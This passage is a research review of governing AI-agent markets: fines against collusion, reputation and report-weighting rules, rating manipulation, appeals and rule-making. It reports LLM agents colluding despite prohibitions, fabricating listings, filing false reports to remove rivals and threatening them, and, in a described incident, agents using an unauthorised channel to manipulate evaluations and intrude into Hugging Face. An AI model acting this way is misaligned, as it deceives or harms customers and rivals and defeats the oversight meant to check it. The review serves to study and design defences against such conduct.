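| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the average grade in all six configurations. The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. No run in any condition received a grade of 0, though even a tiny excess over the equilibrium was enough for a grade of 1.

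The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them.

### Did the fines reduce collusion?

The difference between 50% and 5.6% is far too large to be chance. It is less clear what caused the difference and whether it means customers got a better deal.

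Of the 90 runs under the institution, 81 included at least one warning or sanction, the first of which took effect around the fifth round on average. Firms therefore seem to have changed course after the institution responded to them, rather than because of the threat of a fine alone. They may have been following the institution's advice as much as avoiding its fines, since the notices advised them to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers the specialisation score. A firm that followed this advice and ignored the fines would have looked the same as one deterred by the fines.

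Separating these effects would require a condition with the same notices but no fines, and another with fines but no advice. The researchers did run ablations, which are tests that change one part of a system at a time. They varied how prominent the fines were, when firms received credits, how long fine levels lasted and how many credits were available. They do not report the results, and none of these tests removes the advice while keeping the fines, so the ablations don't show which part of the institution worked.

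A more serious problem is that the Oracle and the final grades rely on the same statistics. The institution penalised concentration and specialisation, and the researchers measured success by the fall in both. Firms can collude without raising either. Suppose both firms cut their output of A and B to the level that a monopolist would choose and split each product equally. Prices would be as high as under a monopoly, but the run would get a grade of 0. The Oracle also checks for firms whose quantities stay unusually similar, so it might detect the collusion, but the grade would still be 0.

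Prices or total output would better show whether competition increased, but the paper reports only market structure and profit. Lower profits under the institution are consistent with more competition, but they also reflect the fines, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

The grade can also exaggerate collusion. A firm that is better at making A might specialise in it without any understanding with its rival. One published notice shows a GPT-5 Mini firm facing fines of 100% of its profits while its only competitor was in good standing, which would be odd if the two had divided the market between them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for the enforcement that defines a cartel instead of screening market outcomes. Such a test would be a useful check on whether the grade measures collusion at all.

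The researchers chose the fines and credits by trying several versions and dropping those that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs, so the result does not come from selecting a lucky trial. But they describe no similar search for the best wording of the prohibition. The experiment therefore compares an institution tuned for this market with a single untuned prohibition.

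The market also had only two firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) increased the number of competing agents from two to five and found that more competitors delay collusion and make it less robust, although three can still sustain it. A larger market might therefore have less collusion for an institution to prevent. Suspension is a strange remedy in a two-firm market because it gives the remaining firm a monopoly. The firms could not leave the market either. In an open market, fines of up to 100% of profit could drive firms out, as high fines did in ANTE's simulation.

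Another experiment gives some evidence that financial penalties work. Garra had two DeepSeek-V3.1 firms compete on price. With one of the prompts, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of unregulated runs. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above that level. Deducting expected damages from the firms' payoffs brought prices close to it, and adding a third firm that set random prices worked even better. This experiment is better evidence about the effect on customers because it measured the price they pay.

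*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement after the fact are not enough, because they depend on violations that a regulator can observe, and reasoning models can collude without leaving usable evidence. The Oracle applies fixed thresholds to public market data, so it needs no evidence of intent, but it may also fine a firm that is not colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier interventions, including the one in the Cournot experiment, acted while collusion was still forming. Fines introduced after months of collusion may not work as well.

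### Why did a written rule work in POLIS?

In POLIS, a model had to decide whether to send a restricted file to another organisation, and no violations occurred in 384 episodes with a detailed written rule. The collusion experiment differed from POLIS in several ways, and 40 of its 90 runs with a written rule ended in severe collusion.

| | POLIS | Collusion experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | sending the file without approval or authorised removal of its sensitive content | coordinating, dividing the market or restricting output |
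| Lawful alternative | ask for approval, worth 9 points instead of 10 | compete, probably for less profit |
| Decisions | at most six actions by one model | repeated rounds between two models that adapt to each other |
| Models | GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-4 Fast |
| Measure of failure | whether the forbidden transfer took place | distance from a competitive benchmark |

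POLIS does provide some evidence about what makes a written rule work. A short version of the rule resulted in 27 violations, so the longer text helped. It stated that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, and it listed what the model could do instead. Without any rule, violations depended on incentives, rising from zero when the internal option's payoff equalled the external one's to 20.8% when it was only a fifth as large. The detailed rule prevented violations at every payoff level, but in a separate study in which X reworded the task, 1.7% of episodes with the detailed rule ended in a violation, compared with 25% without a rule.

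Neither study explains why the prohibition failed in the Cournot market, because no experiment has tested these differences one at a time. The prohibition may have failed because it was hard to apply. Sending a file without approval is usually easy for a model to recognise beforehand, but it is harder to recognise whether making 60 units of A amounts to dividing a market, since that depends on what the rival does over many rounds. The notice also included an instruction to choose the quantities that maximised a firm's own profit, which could lead a firm to make more of whatever it produced most cheaply.

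Another explanation is that the firms had more to lose by complying than the agents in POLIS did. Asking for approval in POLIS meant giving up one point in ten, whereas a firm that stopped dividing the market could lose profit in every later round. The pricing experiments fit this explanation better than one based only on the wording of a single notice. Garra's warning only partly worked, and in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded even when their prompts explicitly told them not to.

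Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the Cournot firms a rule that each can check on its own, such as a requirement that each product make up at least 30% of a firm's output. If the firms still broke the rule, vagueness could not be the whole explanation. If they obeyed it, the researchers would also have to check prices, because two firms can follow the rule while keeping both products scarce.

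## Reputation and reports by other agents

The fines in the collusion experiment relied on market data that anyone could see, but many other violations are visible only to the agent on the other side of the deal. If the seller in the computing deal supplies a slower chip, the buyer agent notices when its job runs late. A report from the buyer costs the platform very little, whereas testing the chip itself would cost more than the goods when the purchase is worth a few cents. But buyers make mistakes, and a rival can send the same report about a seller that did nothing wrong.

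### How a rating becomes a cost

A reputation system collects such reports into a record that future customers consult. Suppose the seller earns $40 on each of 20 deals a month, and one bad rating drives away a tenth of its customers for three months. The seller loses six deals, or $240. If half of all cheated buyers leave such a rating, the expected loss is $120, twice the $60 that the seller saves with the slower chip. This penalty works even if the seller has no deposit, because nobody has to collect it, but it does little to deter a seller that plans to leave the market next week.

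Whether language-model sellers respond to this cost is less certain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% despite instructions to be honest. When the platform lowered their ratings after complaints, they lost sales but barely changed their listings unless software also inserted a note after each drop, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication was 17 to 62 percentage points lower, depending on the model, than among merchants that faced no penalty.

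Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the note never mentioned honesty. However, no group received the same note without the penalty, so the wording may have caused part of the effect. The operator of an open market could send such a note but could not make an agent remember it. Low ratings still protected buyers from merchants that kept lying, because those merchants sold less.

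### Reporting a rival to get rid of it

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what competing agents do when they can report each other. They built three simulated environments:

- **Social media:** 16 to 64 marketing agents post advertisements, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites.
- **Chatbots:** 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer a user's request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
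- **Fishing:** 4 to 20 agents harvest fish from one lake. The fish breed, but if the agents take too many, the stock collapses and nobody earns anything more.

The agents received written norms adapted from Meta's advertising rules, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code on fisheries. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and an agent earned nothing after the platform removed it.

Half the agents in each run were misaligned, meaning that they tended to behave in ways a responsible developer would not want. The researchers fine-tuned some of these agents on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with markets or reporting. They gave the others one of three prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon. Combining three environments with four kinds of misaligned agent gave 12 settings.

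At first, every report removed its target immediately. With the fine-tuned agents, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot environments. The misaligned agents filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to, and some wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate a rival. A few also tried to recruit other agents to file reports, or threatened competitors.

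In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. An advertiser gains votes when any competitor disappears, but a fisher gains most when the platform removes those who break the norms by overfishing. Sellers of computing time are more like the advertisers. Prompted agents were less discriminating, and those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

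A language model was used to label reports as false, and a comparison with a stronger model showed that the first model tended to miss violations. Some of the reports labeled false were therefore probably true. This applies to reports from good and misaligned agents alike, so it doesn't easily explain the large gap between the two groups.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this naive rule with four others. They scored each rule by the ratio of violators to compliant agents it removed, so that random removal would score 1. The table gives each rule's lowest and highest scores across the 12 settings.

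| Rule | What the platform does with a report | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | removes the target | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | asks a small language model, and removes the target if the model confirms the report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | weights reports by the reporter's reliability, and asks the model only when enough weight has built up | 1.25 | 7.65 |
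| EscRepVote | does the same, but each further false report costs the reporter more | 1.77 | 4.47 |

In RepVote, an agent's reliability as a reporter is:

(α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the model confirmed and f the number it rejected. The constants α and β, set to 2 and 1, act as an imaginary starting record, so a new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the model reviews the target once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough for a review, while a less reliable agent needs others to report the same target. After the review, the platform resets the suspicion score to zero and updates the record of every agent that contributed to it.

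The weakness of RepVote is that an agent can offset false reports with true ones. If it files two true reports for every false one, it stays at 2/3 forever. EscRepVote makes this harder by multiplying the penalty for false reports by a factor k and raising it each time:

(α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k set to 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. Consider an agent with two valid and two false reports:

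- RepVote: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57.
- EscRepVote: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 9) = 4/14, or about 0.29.

Two such agents can together trigger a review under RepVote, but EscRepVote requires three. Recovery is also slower under EscRepVote, where the agent needs 16 more valid reports to return to 2/3, compared with two under RepVote. An agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false under RepVote and still stay at 2/3 or above, but only nine under EscRepVote.

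EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, but no rule was best in all of them. Backfire did best in several settings where prompts encouraged agents to abuse reports, because it removed the abusers directly. With fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire did worse than random removal. It treats an honest mistake like a deliberate lie, and it removes honest reporters when the small model wrongly rejects their reports. An operator that does not know what kind of agents it will face should probably prefer EscRepVote, which also needed less computing for reviews than Checked in eight settings.

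Small differences between the scores mean little. With fine-tuned agents on social media, EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the main experiment, which used eight random seeds, and 3.40 in a separate test with four.

The experiment was also too short to reveal a problem for long-lived agents. Under EscRepVote, any steady error rate eventually drives reliability towards zero. An honest reporter that is wrong once in every 20 reports would have a reliability of 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.54 after 200, so the platform would start to ignore one of its most experienced reporters. Letting old mistakes expire would fix this, though a patient abuser would benefit too.

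### Will agents pay to punish free riders?

Agents in these simulations lost nothing by filing a report unless the model rejected it. Punishing a violator directly usually makes the punisher worse off, so each agent would rather leave it to others. In a 1992 model, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that cooperation can persist despite this problem if enough members of a group punish both defectors and those who fail to punish them.

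Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated eight language-model agents that ate in groups of four and split the bill, so when one agent ordered the expensive meal, the others paid for most of it. Some agents punished those who did this, and after each meal agents tended to copy strategies that had earned more. When the researchers let the model set the size of the penalties, most agents ended up ordering expensive meals until somebody punished them. When the researchers fixed the penalty at three or six times its cost to the punisher, most agents ended up with strategies that punish.

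This is a reason for a platform to set penalties itself. It is weak evidence that models will choose to punish, because the prompts assigned each agent a strategy and an equation determined how strategies spread. The evidence also comes from only six runs, one for each combination of starting strategies and penalties.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents decide how much to contribute to a shared project and whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. A member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give it one. Humans in an earlier experiment had punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the humans, but o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed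 a quarter of its tokens or less 69% of the time. The agents' labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other experiments found agents that were eager to punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), no agents declined to pay to punish selfishness until they were given individual personas, and then only some did. In three of the four simulated versions, agents then entrusted more money to punishers than to non-punishers. *Outraged AI* (2025), which had models judge unfair treatment of others, concludes that the models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. Because the results vary so much, an operator should not count on agents to impose penalties.

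Sharing what they know may be enough to keep agents cooperating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a system in which agents broadcast judgments of conduct they have witnessed, and each agent consults these messages and its own memory before it acts. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises that paper's finding that such gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. In a market, an agent that hears about a cheat can buy elsewhere, which is usually cheaper than paying to punish the cheat, but it still has to know whether the gossip is true.

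### False praise and smears

ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, already provides a public rating system, but it is easy to manipulate. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, which covered more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Raters do not have to show that they ever bought anything.

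On Base, submitting a rating cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70. One rating could also outweigh all the others, because the standard's own summary is a plain average and the permitted values are practically unlimited. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced it to zero.

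Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated raters by tracing which wallet first funded each rater's wallet. Raters that shared a funding source made up 73.5% of all raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without their ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had no ratings. Unrelated raters can also share a source, for example by withdrawing money from the same exchange, so these figures may overstate coordination. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspect ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain.

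The paper recommends several changes:

- Use the median rating, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half the ratings.
- Require each rating to refer to a real payment or completed task.
- Limit the influence of each principal, rather than each wallet.
- Make raters put up a stake, which they lose if somebody successfully disputes the rating.

Proof of payment doesn't guarantee that a rating is genuine, because a seller can buy from itself and get its money back, as many x402 wallets appear to do. A commission would make this expensive. At 5%, a fake rating based on a $500 purchase would cost the seller $25. A rival that wanted to smear the seller would have to pay the full $500, though it would receive the computing time.

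Honest complaints can be wrong too. For these, Yang and colleagues propose a tolerance band. The seller's reputation falls each round by:

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, τ the rate that the platform forgives and r the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. The constant c sets the overall severity. In their simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and the platform forgave complaint rates up to 7.5%. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 96% under the classic Beta rule, which rates a seller by a formula like RepVote's. The constant λ was about 3.6, so for the same excess complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation was penalized 4.6 times as heavily as one with a reputation of 0. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller's claims, so each complaint probably reflects more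 deception.

The band allows for mistaken complaints but not malicious ones. An honest seller with 100 sales and five mistaken complaints would exceed the limit if a rival added three more, so the platform would still need to filter out complaints from rivals before applying the formula.

### Retaliation

A buyer may keep quiet about a bad seller if the seller can retaliate with a bad rating or a false report. ERC-8004 makes retaliation easy because each rating is public and shows the rater's address. A rater can mark a rating as revoked but cannot delete it.

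Anonymity is the obvious way to protect reporters from retaliation. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents learned who had left the market but not who had reported them. The platform knew who had made each report, so it could track each reporter's reliability. Anonymity would be harder to keep in a small market, where a seller with one customer that morning can guess who complained. The platform could publish ratings in weekly batches, but this would leave other buyers unwarned for a few days. If both parties rate each other, it could also withhold the two ratings until both have arrived or a deadline has passed.

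### Newcomers

New sellers have no record to lose, and some language-model sellers plan to take advantage of this. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which ratings appeared only after a delay, and asked GPT-4o sellers about their plans before they acted. In 43% of cases, the answers showed an intention to exploit the early period without ratings, and in 63%, an intention to return under a new identity. Every seller planned to cheat just before the market closed. The questions may have prompted some of these plans, but the sellers did have an incentive to cheat, since selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earned $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale.

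The researchers tested a remedy called a warrant, a deposit that a seller attaches to a particular claim. A buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and a seller that lied then loses $8, which turns its $6 profit into a $2 loss. With warrants available, deceptive sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, and both honest trade and buyers' gains increased. Warrants suit new sellers, who can offer a deposit in place of a history, and they also deter lying by sellers that are about to leave. But when the researchers told sellers that there was a price war, deception was about as common with warrants as without.

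In this simulation, challenges always revealed the truth. If the judge could make mistakes, buyers would have a reason to challenge honest sellers. For example, if a buyer pays $1 for each challenge and receives $8 when it wins, false challenges are profitable once the judge upholds more than one in eight of them. To weaken this incentive, the platform could send part of the deposit to a common fund instead of giving it all to the buyer.

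New reporters raise a similar problem. In EscRepVote, an agent whose reliability has fallen to 0.29 can return under a new name and start again at 2/3. If new agents started at 1/3 and the threshold stayed the same, two new agents would have to agree to trigger a review. This would make abuse harder, but an honest newcomer that was the only witness to a fraud could not trigger one by itself.

### Appeals

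In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, removal was permanent, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters approved it. For future work, they suggest following a first check that uses little compute with an arbiter that uses more, and using milder penalties such as temporary suspension when the evidence is ambiguous. A market could combine these by suspending an agent after the first check and removing it only if it doesn't appeal or loses the appeal. ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to a rating, but this is not an appeal process because nobody decides who is right.

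Reporters need a right of appeal as well, because escalating penalties magnify mistakes made when a report is first checked. For example, the agent with two valid and two false reports has a reliability of 0.29. If an arbiter finds that one of the reports judged false was true, the agent has three valid reports and one false one, and its reliability rises to 5/9, or about 0.56.

An appeal fee, refunded to winners, would discourage agents from appealing every decision. For purchases of a few cents, an arbiter would cost more than the money in dispute, so the platform could hear appeals only when accumulated complaints threaten a suspension. The platform must also decide who compensates innocent sellers for sales lost while they waited. Charging the reporter would make honest buyers reluctant to report, so a fund paid for by fees seems better unless the reporter lied.

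A seller can profit from a false report that suspends a rival even briefly, if the rival misses one large order as a result. The platform could reduce this profit by limiting the size of a suspected seller's new contracts during an appeal instead of stopping its sales. A dishonest seller could then keep cheating on small orders until the arbiter ruled, so the platform would also need to hold buyers' payments to the seller in escrow.

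## Who makes and changes the rules

An appeal can correct a wrong decision about one seller, but if the rule itself is bad, such as a definition of delivery that lets sellers cut off access at 12:05, somebody has to change it. A designer can work out the rules before the market opens, software can adjust them while the market is running, or the participants can vote on them.

### Computing a law in advance

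*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) developed the first approach for robots that share a grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse. It is difficult to decide how much to restrict the robots. One of the paper's traffic laws makes every robot follow the same winding loop through all the cells. The robots never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the cell next to it. A second law, for robots that can detect others close by, uses one-way lanes and priority at junctions. Under this law, on a large grid with few enough robots, travelling a distance equal to the grid's width takes at most about three times the time a robot would need alone.

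In the general version of the problem, a social law is a list of actions and the conditions under which each is forbidden. The designer also lists "focal states", the situations that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state can make a legal plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail because it lets other agents block the plan or because it leaves the agent too few actions to make one.

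Finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly but may take exponentially long to find one. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot must pass three bottlenecks, and each practice below is safe only if the law bans its opposite:

- At the first, the robot can keep right or give way to loaded robots.
- At the second, it can keep left or give way to loaded robots.
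- At the third, it can keep left or give way to empty robots.

The law can require robots to keep right or left, and to give way to loaded or empty robots, which makes four candidates. Keeping right and giving way to loaded robots works at the first two bottlenecks but fails at the third. Only keeping left and giving way to loaded robots works at all three. The designer can't settle the choices one at a time, and 30 two-way choices would produce more than a billion candidates. Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof uses the same construction, with three options at each step.

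The search is fast if each state has few possible moves, there are few focal states, and short, predictable plans connect them. A slow search may also be acceptable, since the designer runs it only once, before launch. If several laws are useful, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) recommends one that restricts agents as little as possible, leaving them room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

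A bigger problem for markets is that the approach assumes every agent obeys the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when different people design the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. Computing laws in advance therefore suits rules that a platform can regiment, such as the order of messages in an auction. The designer also has to know what the agents can do and what they want, which the operator of an open market does not know.

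### Rules that tune themselves

An autonomic electronic institution changes its own norms to meet its goals. In *Towards Self-configuration in Autonomic Electronic Institutions*, Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar define these goals as ranges for quantities the institution can measure, such as a maximum number of collisions. The norms contain adjustable numbers, such as the size of a fine. An evolutionary algorithm tests many settings in simulation, keeps those that come closest to the goals and recombines them.

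Bou and colleagues, in *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*, tested this on ten simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights. The institution set fines for breaking two rules on giving way, and decided how many police to deploy. The researchers created seven populations of cars, which became more obedient only when a fine exceeded a threshold. The search found fines just above these thresholds, such as 11 and 9 for cars with a threshold of 8 points.

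To adapt during a run, the institution needed a way to identify its current population. Bou and colleagues simulated each population under 108 settings and stored the 756 results. Every 2,000 time steps, the institution checked whether it was meeting its goals. If it wasn't, it found the stored result most like the current situation and switched to the best settings for the population in that result. The researchers report that the institution adapted successfully.

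These cars did not learn, but a seller agent might learn to behave well until the fines fall and then start cheating. Tuning also does not check whether the target is a good one. If a platform's target is to keep disputes below 2% of sales, its software could meet it by raising the fee for filing a dispute, so that cheated buyers stop complaining. Somebody outside the tuning process has to choose the target and notice when the software meets it in the wrong way.

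### Ostrom's principles as software

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a limited resource, in countries including Spain, Switzerland and Japan. Many had avoided exhausting it by making and enforcing their own rules, and Ostrom identified eight principles behind the institutions that lasted. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses six of these principles as rules in the event calculus.

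| Ostrom's principle | Executable version |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | only members have the power to request a share |
| Rules that fit local conditions | the institution can switch its method of allocation |
| Those affected help choose the rules | each member can cast one vote while a ballot is open |
| Accountable monitors | a monitor must also be a member |
| Graduated sanctions | early offences bring suspension, later ones exclusion |
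| Cheap conflict resolution | a member can appeal against a sanction |

After a ballot closes, an agent in the role of "head" is obliged to declare the winner under the current counting method, and this declaration changes the rule. The two principles left out are that outside authorities respect the community's right to govern itself, and that small institutions can nest inside larger ones.

The simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of up to 10,000 units. Members together asked for about 4,500 units a step, while the refill varied from under 3,500 to over 4,500. Members could vote for either a queue, which met requests in full until the pool ran out, or equal rations. They chose the queue when the pool was more than about three-quarters full and rations otherwise. Each combination of principles was run 100 times, for up to 500 steps.

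In the first test, every member obeyed the rules, but half the outsiders stole. With well-guarded boundaries and an allocation method, about four-fifths of the pools ran out of resources at around step 140. When members could also vote on the allocation method, all 100 pools lasted to the end.

In a harder test, half the members took up to 20% more than their share, and some others took the wrong amount by mistake.

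| Principles in use | What happened | Total units obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, allocation and voting | four-fifths of pools ran dry before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765,000 |
| Monitoring added | few ran dry, but far more than 50 members were expelled | 1,000,000 |
| Graduated sanctions added | none ran dry, and many more members stayed | 1,537,000 |
| Appeals added | very few ran dry, and still more members stayed | 1,581,000 |

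The theoretical maximum was about 2 million units. Graduated sanctions made such a difference because they gave honest members another chance after a mistake and gave cheats a chance to reform.

The voting simulation shows the value of reacting quickly, but not that participants choose better rules. Members voted at every step, whereas in the runs without voting, an outside authority chose between the same two methods in the same way but only every 50 steps. A simple program that checked the pool at every step might have done just as well as voting.

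Pitt and colleagues also conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to last, which is too strong. When all members obeyed, the first three principles were enough, and adding heavy monitoring emptied every pool before step 150. Checking a tenth of the members used about 500 units a step. The simulation also left out the resources needed to hold votes.

### Rules for changing rules

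Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules determine who gets what day to day, collective-choice rules determine how members set the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may set the collective-choice rules. Rules at the lower levels are easier to change. Pitt and colleagues left out the constitutional level, so their agents could never replace the head.

In a framework by Artikis, agents can pause a procedure to debate its rules, and pause that debate to change how they debate. Separate rules specify who may start a debate, which roles the agents take in it and which parts of the procedure they may alter. For example, a computing market could let any principal with an open contract propose a new definition of delivery, and require a majority of buyers and a majority of sellers to approve it.

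Some rules should be harder to change than others. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a machine-readable constitution for the agents that control buildings. It would bind all agents, whoever built them, and would be harder to amend than ordinary rules. Ghoroghi notes that existing frameworks can represent rules at different levels but offer no theory of which rule belongs at which level.

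In a market, the right to appeal and the ban on sham trades are good candidates for protection. The amendment procedure needs the same protection. If changing the right to appeal takes two-thirds of the votes but changing the voting threshold takes only a simple majority, that majority can lower the threshold and then abolish appeals.

Whoever changes a rule must also decide whether the change applies to contracts already in force. Suppose the market closes the 12:05 loophole by requiring sellers to keep machines available after delivery. Applying the change to existing deals is unfair to a seller that set a low price because its machines are sometimes interrupted. If the change applies only to new agreements, a buyer with a one-year supply agreement remains exposed to the loophole until the agreement ends. A reasonable compromise is to apply the change to every order placed after it takes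 effect, including orders under older agreements, and to give sellers enough notice to change their prices. Each order should record which version of the rulebook governs it, because governors on different machines may receive an update at different times.

A majority should not be able to rewrite existing debts. Otherwise, buyers who outnumber sellers could accept deliveries at $500 and then vote to cut the price to $300.

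### One owner with many agents

Pitt and colleagues give each member agent one vote, and their model doesn't include owners. This is dangerous in a market where a principal can copy an agent at almost no cost. If 100 principals have one agent each, another principal that registers 101 copies of its own can pass any rule that needs a simple majority, even if everyone else votes against it. If only 20 of the others vote, it needs 21 copies.

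Requiring a two-thirds majority makes it harder for the owner to force a change through but easier to block one. Forcing a change through now takes 200 copies. Blocking one that all the others want takes only 51, down from 100 under simple majority rule. An owner that profits from the 12:05 loophole only has to block its repeal, so the stricter threshold helps it.

Whoever captures a vote can also use it to remove opponents. In one version of Pitt and colleagues' rules, members vote on exclusions. A successful vote gives an official the power to exclude anyone, but the official has permission to exclude a member only if that member has reached a set level of sanctions. An owner with enough copies and a cooperative official could therefore expel an innocent rival, and the expulsion would take effect even though the rules forbid it.

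The obvious remedy is one vote per principal, which requires proof that two accounts belong to different principals. The market could instead weight votes by the fees each principal has paid. Copies would then add no voting weight, but the largest traders would dominate, and if fees were low, a principal could buy votes cheaply with sham trades.

### Whose interests do the votes express?

Even with one vote per principal, agents may not vote as their principals would wish. If a principal cares about privacy but doesn't think to mention it, an agent told to buy computing time cheaply might vote to abolish a privacy rule that raises prices. The principal could approve each vote, but few people would read a hundred proposals a week.

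The votes may not be independent either. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that apparently separate agents may share a model and therefore its errors. If 600 of 1,000 principals use the same model, one quirk in how it interprets a proposal could decide the result.

Törnberg also describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, developed shared conventions and tried to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation system. If agents can adopt shared aims that nobody gave them, they could also vote for rules that serve those aims, although this incident involved no voting.

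Agents that faithfully represent their users can still vote for rules that harm others. Sellers who agree to sell less raise prices for buyers, and a vote among sellers for a minimum price would create a cartel. A fishery is different because users who agree to catch less preserve the fish for one another. Ostrom's principles therefore seem better suited to things that all participants share, such as an arbitrator's time or the platform's capacity, than to prices and output. People affected by the market who have no agent in it also get no vote.

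### Human control and fast adjustment

Törnberg's answer is that humans should keep authority over a population's goals and over which risks are acceptable, and should answer to the people affected, while agents decide how to pursue the goals. This is one of seven principles, illustrated in the paper mainly with scientific publishing. Applied to a market, they could mean:

1. **Reciprocal contribution:** agents that use shared services, such as dispute resolution, help to provide them.
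2. **Accountable authority:** arbitrators record their reasons, and others can challenge their decisions.
3. **Separate functions:** an agent that sells computing time does not also certify its quality.
4. **Independent judgment:** reviewers come from different owners and, if possible, use different models.
5. **Criticism and correction:** the market rewards those who find errors and reopens decisions that relied on them.
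6. **Human direction:** people set the goals and limits.
7. **Learning and adaptation:** the market compares alternative rules and revises them under human oversight.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, proposes a similar hierarchy, in which human values constrain the governance rules, which in turn constrain economic activity. Ruan checked the public documentation of OpenClaw, a large ecosystem of independently run agents, for 64 institutional functions and found at most 19% of them, with almost no active governance. The 64 functions come from a sociological theory that not everyone accepts, and the percentage depends heavily on the choice of theory. Ruan argues that such institutions are easier to build now, before agents' habits become fixed.

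The main argument for adaptive rules is speed. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, most resource pools were depleted under an authority that chose sensibly but too rarely. A human committee that meets weekly is also too slow for a market where agents can repeat an exploit thousands of times overnight. Human control can also mean control by the operator, whose interests may differ from its users'.

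There is little evidence on either side. Adaptive rules have worked in simulations, but the agents were simple programs that never tried to manipulate the process. The 2026 proposals for human control don't include experiments that test it. Ghoroghi's paper is a research agenda, while Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that puts five of the principles into practice, but reports no results from it yet.

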